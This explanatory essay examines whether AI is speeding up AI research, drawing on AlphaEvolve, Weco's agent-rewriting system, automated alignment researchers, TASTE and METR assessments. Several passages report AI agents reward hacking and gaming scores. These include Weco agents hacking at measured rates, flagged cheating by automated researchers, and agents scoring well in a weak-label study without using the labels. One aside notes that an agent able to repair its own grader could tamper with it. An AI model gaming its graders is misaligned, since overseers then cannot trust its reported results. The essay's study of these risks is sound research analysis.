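In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system for problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. The system found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up an operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the model's training by 1%.

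Gemini models therefore reduced the time needed to train their successors, which is literally recursive. But the two figures for the second result imply that the operation took only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that. Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and said that the gains took months to reach the next version of the system.

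People also work faster with AI on tasks of this kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

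### An agent that rewrites another agent

The start-up Weco AI used automatic scores to improve a research agent itself. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that controls how the model searches for solutions, what it remembers and how it checks its work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two such agents. The inner agent tries to improve programs that have a measurable goal, such as a model's accuracy. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's harness, while both agents' language models stay the same. Software then runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps it only if its average score on hidden data beats the best so far.

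In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

Some of these gains could be false, because scores vary from run to run. Suppose that none of the rewrites made any difference. The second agent would then have a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of apparent improvements in a series of 100 agents is

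1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs of the experiment accepted two and four rewrites respectively, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. A lucky score can also do lasting damage, because the system then builds on the agent that got it.

Tests that played no part in the selection are better evidence. The final agent beat the original on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. But an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of them, so the later rewrites didn't help consistently. The final harness also contained a rule for discounting lucky scores, but when the researchers replayed the tests, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

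The rewritten agents did less reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips, then put that code into real training programs to see whether it was still faster. By this measure, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one. The newsletter issue *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (The Innermost Loop, 2026) gave the figures from Weco's first announcement as 63% and 34%. The final agent also repaired a scoring program that crashed whenever a single test failed. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can repair its own grader could presumably also tamper with it.

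A recursive process requires the improved agent to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the rewriting and comparing it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 for the rewritten agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The rewritten agent came close to its final score in about 20 steps, and the engineers' agent in about 40. But the runs varied too much to support a conclusion, and more runs would have been too expensive. In terms of the earlier formula for a chain of gains, the researchers found a first gain but couldn't measure r.

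### Automated researchers with a benchmark to improve

Methods for training a model to behave well take longer to grade than code speedups, but many kinds of misbehavior have benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten of these kinds, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and leaking private information. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result.

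The score was based on three to five benchmarks for each problem. If c is the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method closes on one benchmark, the overall score for n benchmarks is

(c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the distance on three benchmarks scores 43%, but a method that makes no progress on even one of the three scores zero. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting a single weak test. When the researchers used only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

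For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence that small runs can stand in for larger ones, but leading models are far more than 4.7 times the size of a small test model.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the distance and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' advantage came largely from being able to get a grade and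 try again. Starting them from a human idea didn't help.

The scoring program rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a loop that accepted such losses every round could seriously damage the model.

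A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Cheating was a bigger problem in an earlier study, which tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. This is close to the question of whether a judge can train a solver that is better than the judge. Anthropic reports that on chat data, its agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using weak labels instead of true ones, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. Methods tuned by people mostly recovered about 20%. On math and coding, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak labels, so the researchers didn't use those scores to guide the search.

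The August study also came close to having one model train its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the early version's score on a behavioral audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

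Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect progress to be harder where there is no benchmark, because the agents would have nothing to measure their improvement against. New kinds of misbehavior may have no benchmark yet, and other kinds may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take much longer than 30 minutes. They suggest that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general capability.

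### Research without a score

A researcher has to choose which ideas to test before any benchmark can grade them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this judgment with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) that two scored near chance and one below it.

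A judge that is right 60% of the time may still be useful, because Gupta and Joshi's review showed that some models can learn despite a 40% rate of random errors. But a model's errors about research may be systematic, and testing even one proposal can take months. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would work.

Srikanth and colleagues cite two studies comparing research ideas from language models with those from human experts. Reviewers judged the models' ideas more novel, but the models' advantage shrank once researchers carried out the ideas. A loop that rewarded proposals for impressing a reader would therefore train the model partly on a false signal.

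METR has found a similar divide between checkable and uncheckable work. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

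METR also gave models research tasks without a definite answer. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result matters for self-improvement because a model that can't design a good test can't extend automatic grading to new kinds of work. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so this weakness may not last.

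Poor judgment matters most when the people checking the work have the same weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating research that people struggle to evaluate could convince them that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. A flawed argument for safety could pass every available check, and the next model's developers would then rely on it.

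### The overall pace of AI research

If AI could do only the easily graded parts of research, overall progress might speed up very little. Three leading companies have released evidence on this, and their figures differ.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of research activity. A November follow-up reported that agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

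In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Ease of grading doesn't explain this difference well, since software can test and time code. AlphaEvolve succeeded at similar coding work, but it could make many scored attempts at one small problem, while OpenAI's figures cover whole tasks that researchers handed over.

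Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

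A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, a looser standard than a measurable speed-up. AI could do much of the work on each model without speeding up releases if the work had also become harder. The October finding is better evidence on pace because it compares progress over time.

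The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes these findings and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

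Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, so it mostly reflects work that can be graded. Epoch AI separately analyzed public data and found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

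Benchmarks can also overstate how much work AI can do inside a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark results with internal data on the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and often have no program to score them.

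### Computing power and experiment time

If computing power limited research more than the ability to judge ideas did, even a perfect judge would have to wait for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. If better methods and more computing power for training had each supplied half of the earlier growth in capability, and only the methods sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double its pace.

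Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor, L, and computing power for experiments, E. In Cotra's simple model, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

√(L × E)

If E stays the same, tripling this rate takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times as much, and perhaps 10 times by now, because each new discovery is harder than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

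In this model, limited computing power therefore weakens the effect of extra labor but never blocks it, because enough labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. That may be too optimistic. Under Amdahl's law, which Lambert used to argue that progress will be closer to linear, the time needed for experiments would eventually cap the speedup from extra labor. METR may have evidence on which formula fits better, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

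Better judgment can also partly make up for a lack of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, 10 of which would work, but has the computing power to test only 10. Picking at random, it will find one good idea on average. By the earlier formula for filtered answers, a judge that accepts 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones would raise that average to about three, the same gain as tripling the number of experiments. A judge that accepts 60% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones, roughly the accuracy of the best model on TASTE, would raise it only to 1.4. The value of self-grading in AI research therefore depends on whether models learn to predict the results of experiments before they are run.

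### How much of this came from self-grading

Almost none of the documented gains came from a model judging its own work. AlphaEvolve relied on programs that ran and scored the code, and Weco's system relied on hidden test data. The automated alignment researchers came somewhat closer, since they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model and about 74% of their methods trained the small model on text it had written. But benchmark scores determined which methods counted as successful.

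In that study, AI models graded free-form answers on some benchmarks, and one Claude model both wrote the test conversations for the behavioral audits and graded the responses. In the Opus experiment, the audit was the score that Sonnet was trying to raise, so an AI's grades helped decide how Anthropic's own model should be trained. The model in training didn't grade itself, but this setup could have weaknesses similar to those of self-grading if the grader and the model share blind spots.

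Researchers are also trying to improve the evaluator as the agent improves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system that keeps its evaluator fixed for a period while it searches for better agents. A new evaluator can then replace the old one only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system discards the old evaluator's scores and continues under the stricter standard. As with DeepSeekMath-V2, the evaluator improves without people grading every result, but showing that it has improved requires a set of correct answers. Hardly any such answers exist for choosing a research direction. The survey by Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the self-improvement systems it covered worked toward a fixed outside standard.

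Unpublished work inside AI companies could be different. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the company's speed-up to AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's models had begun to judge which ideas were worth testing or were only carrying out people's ideas much faster.
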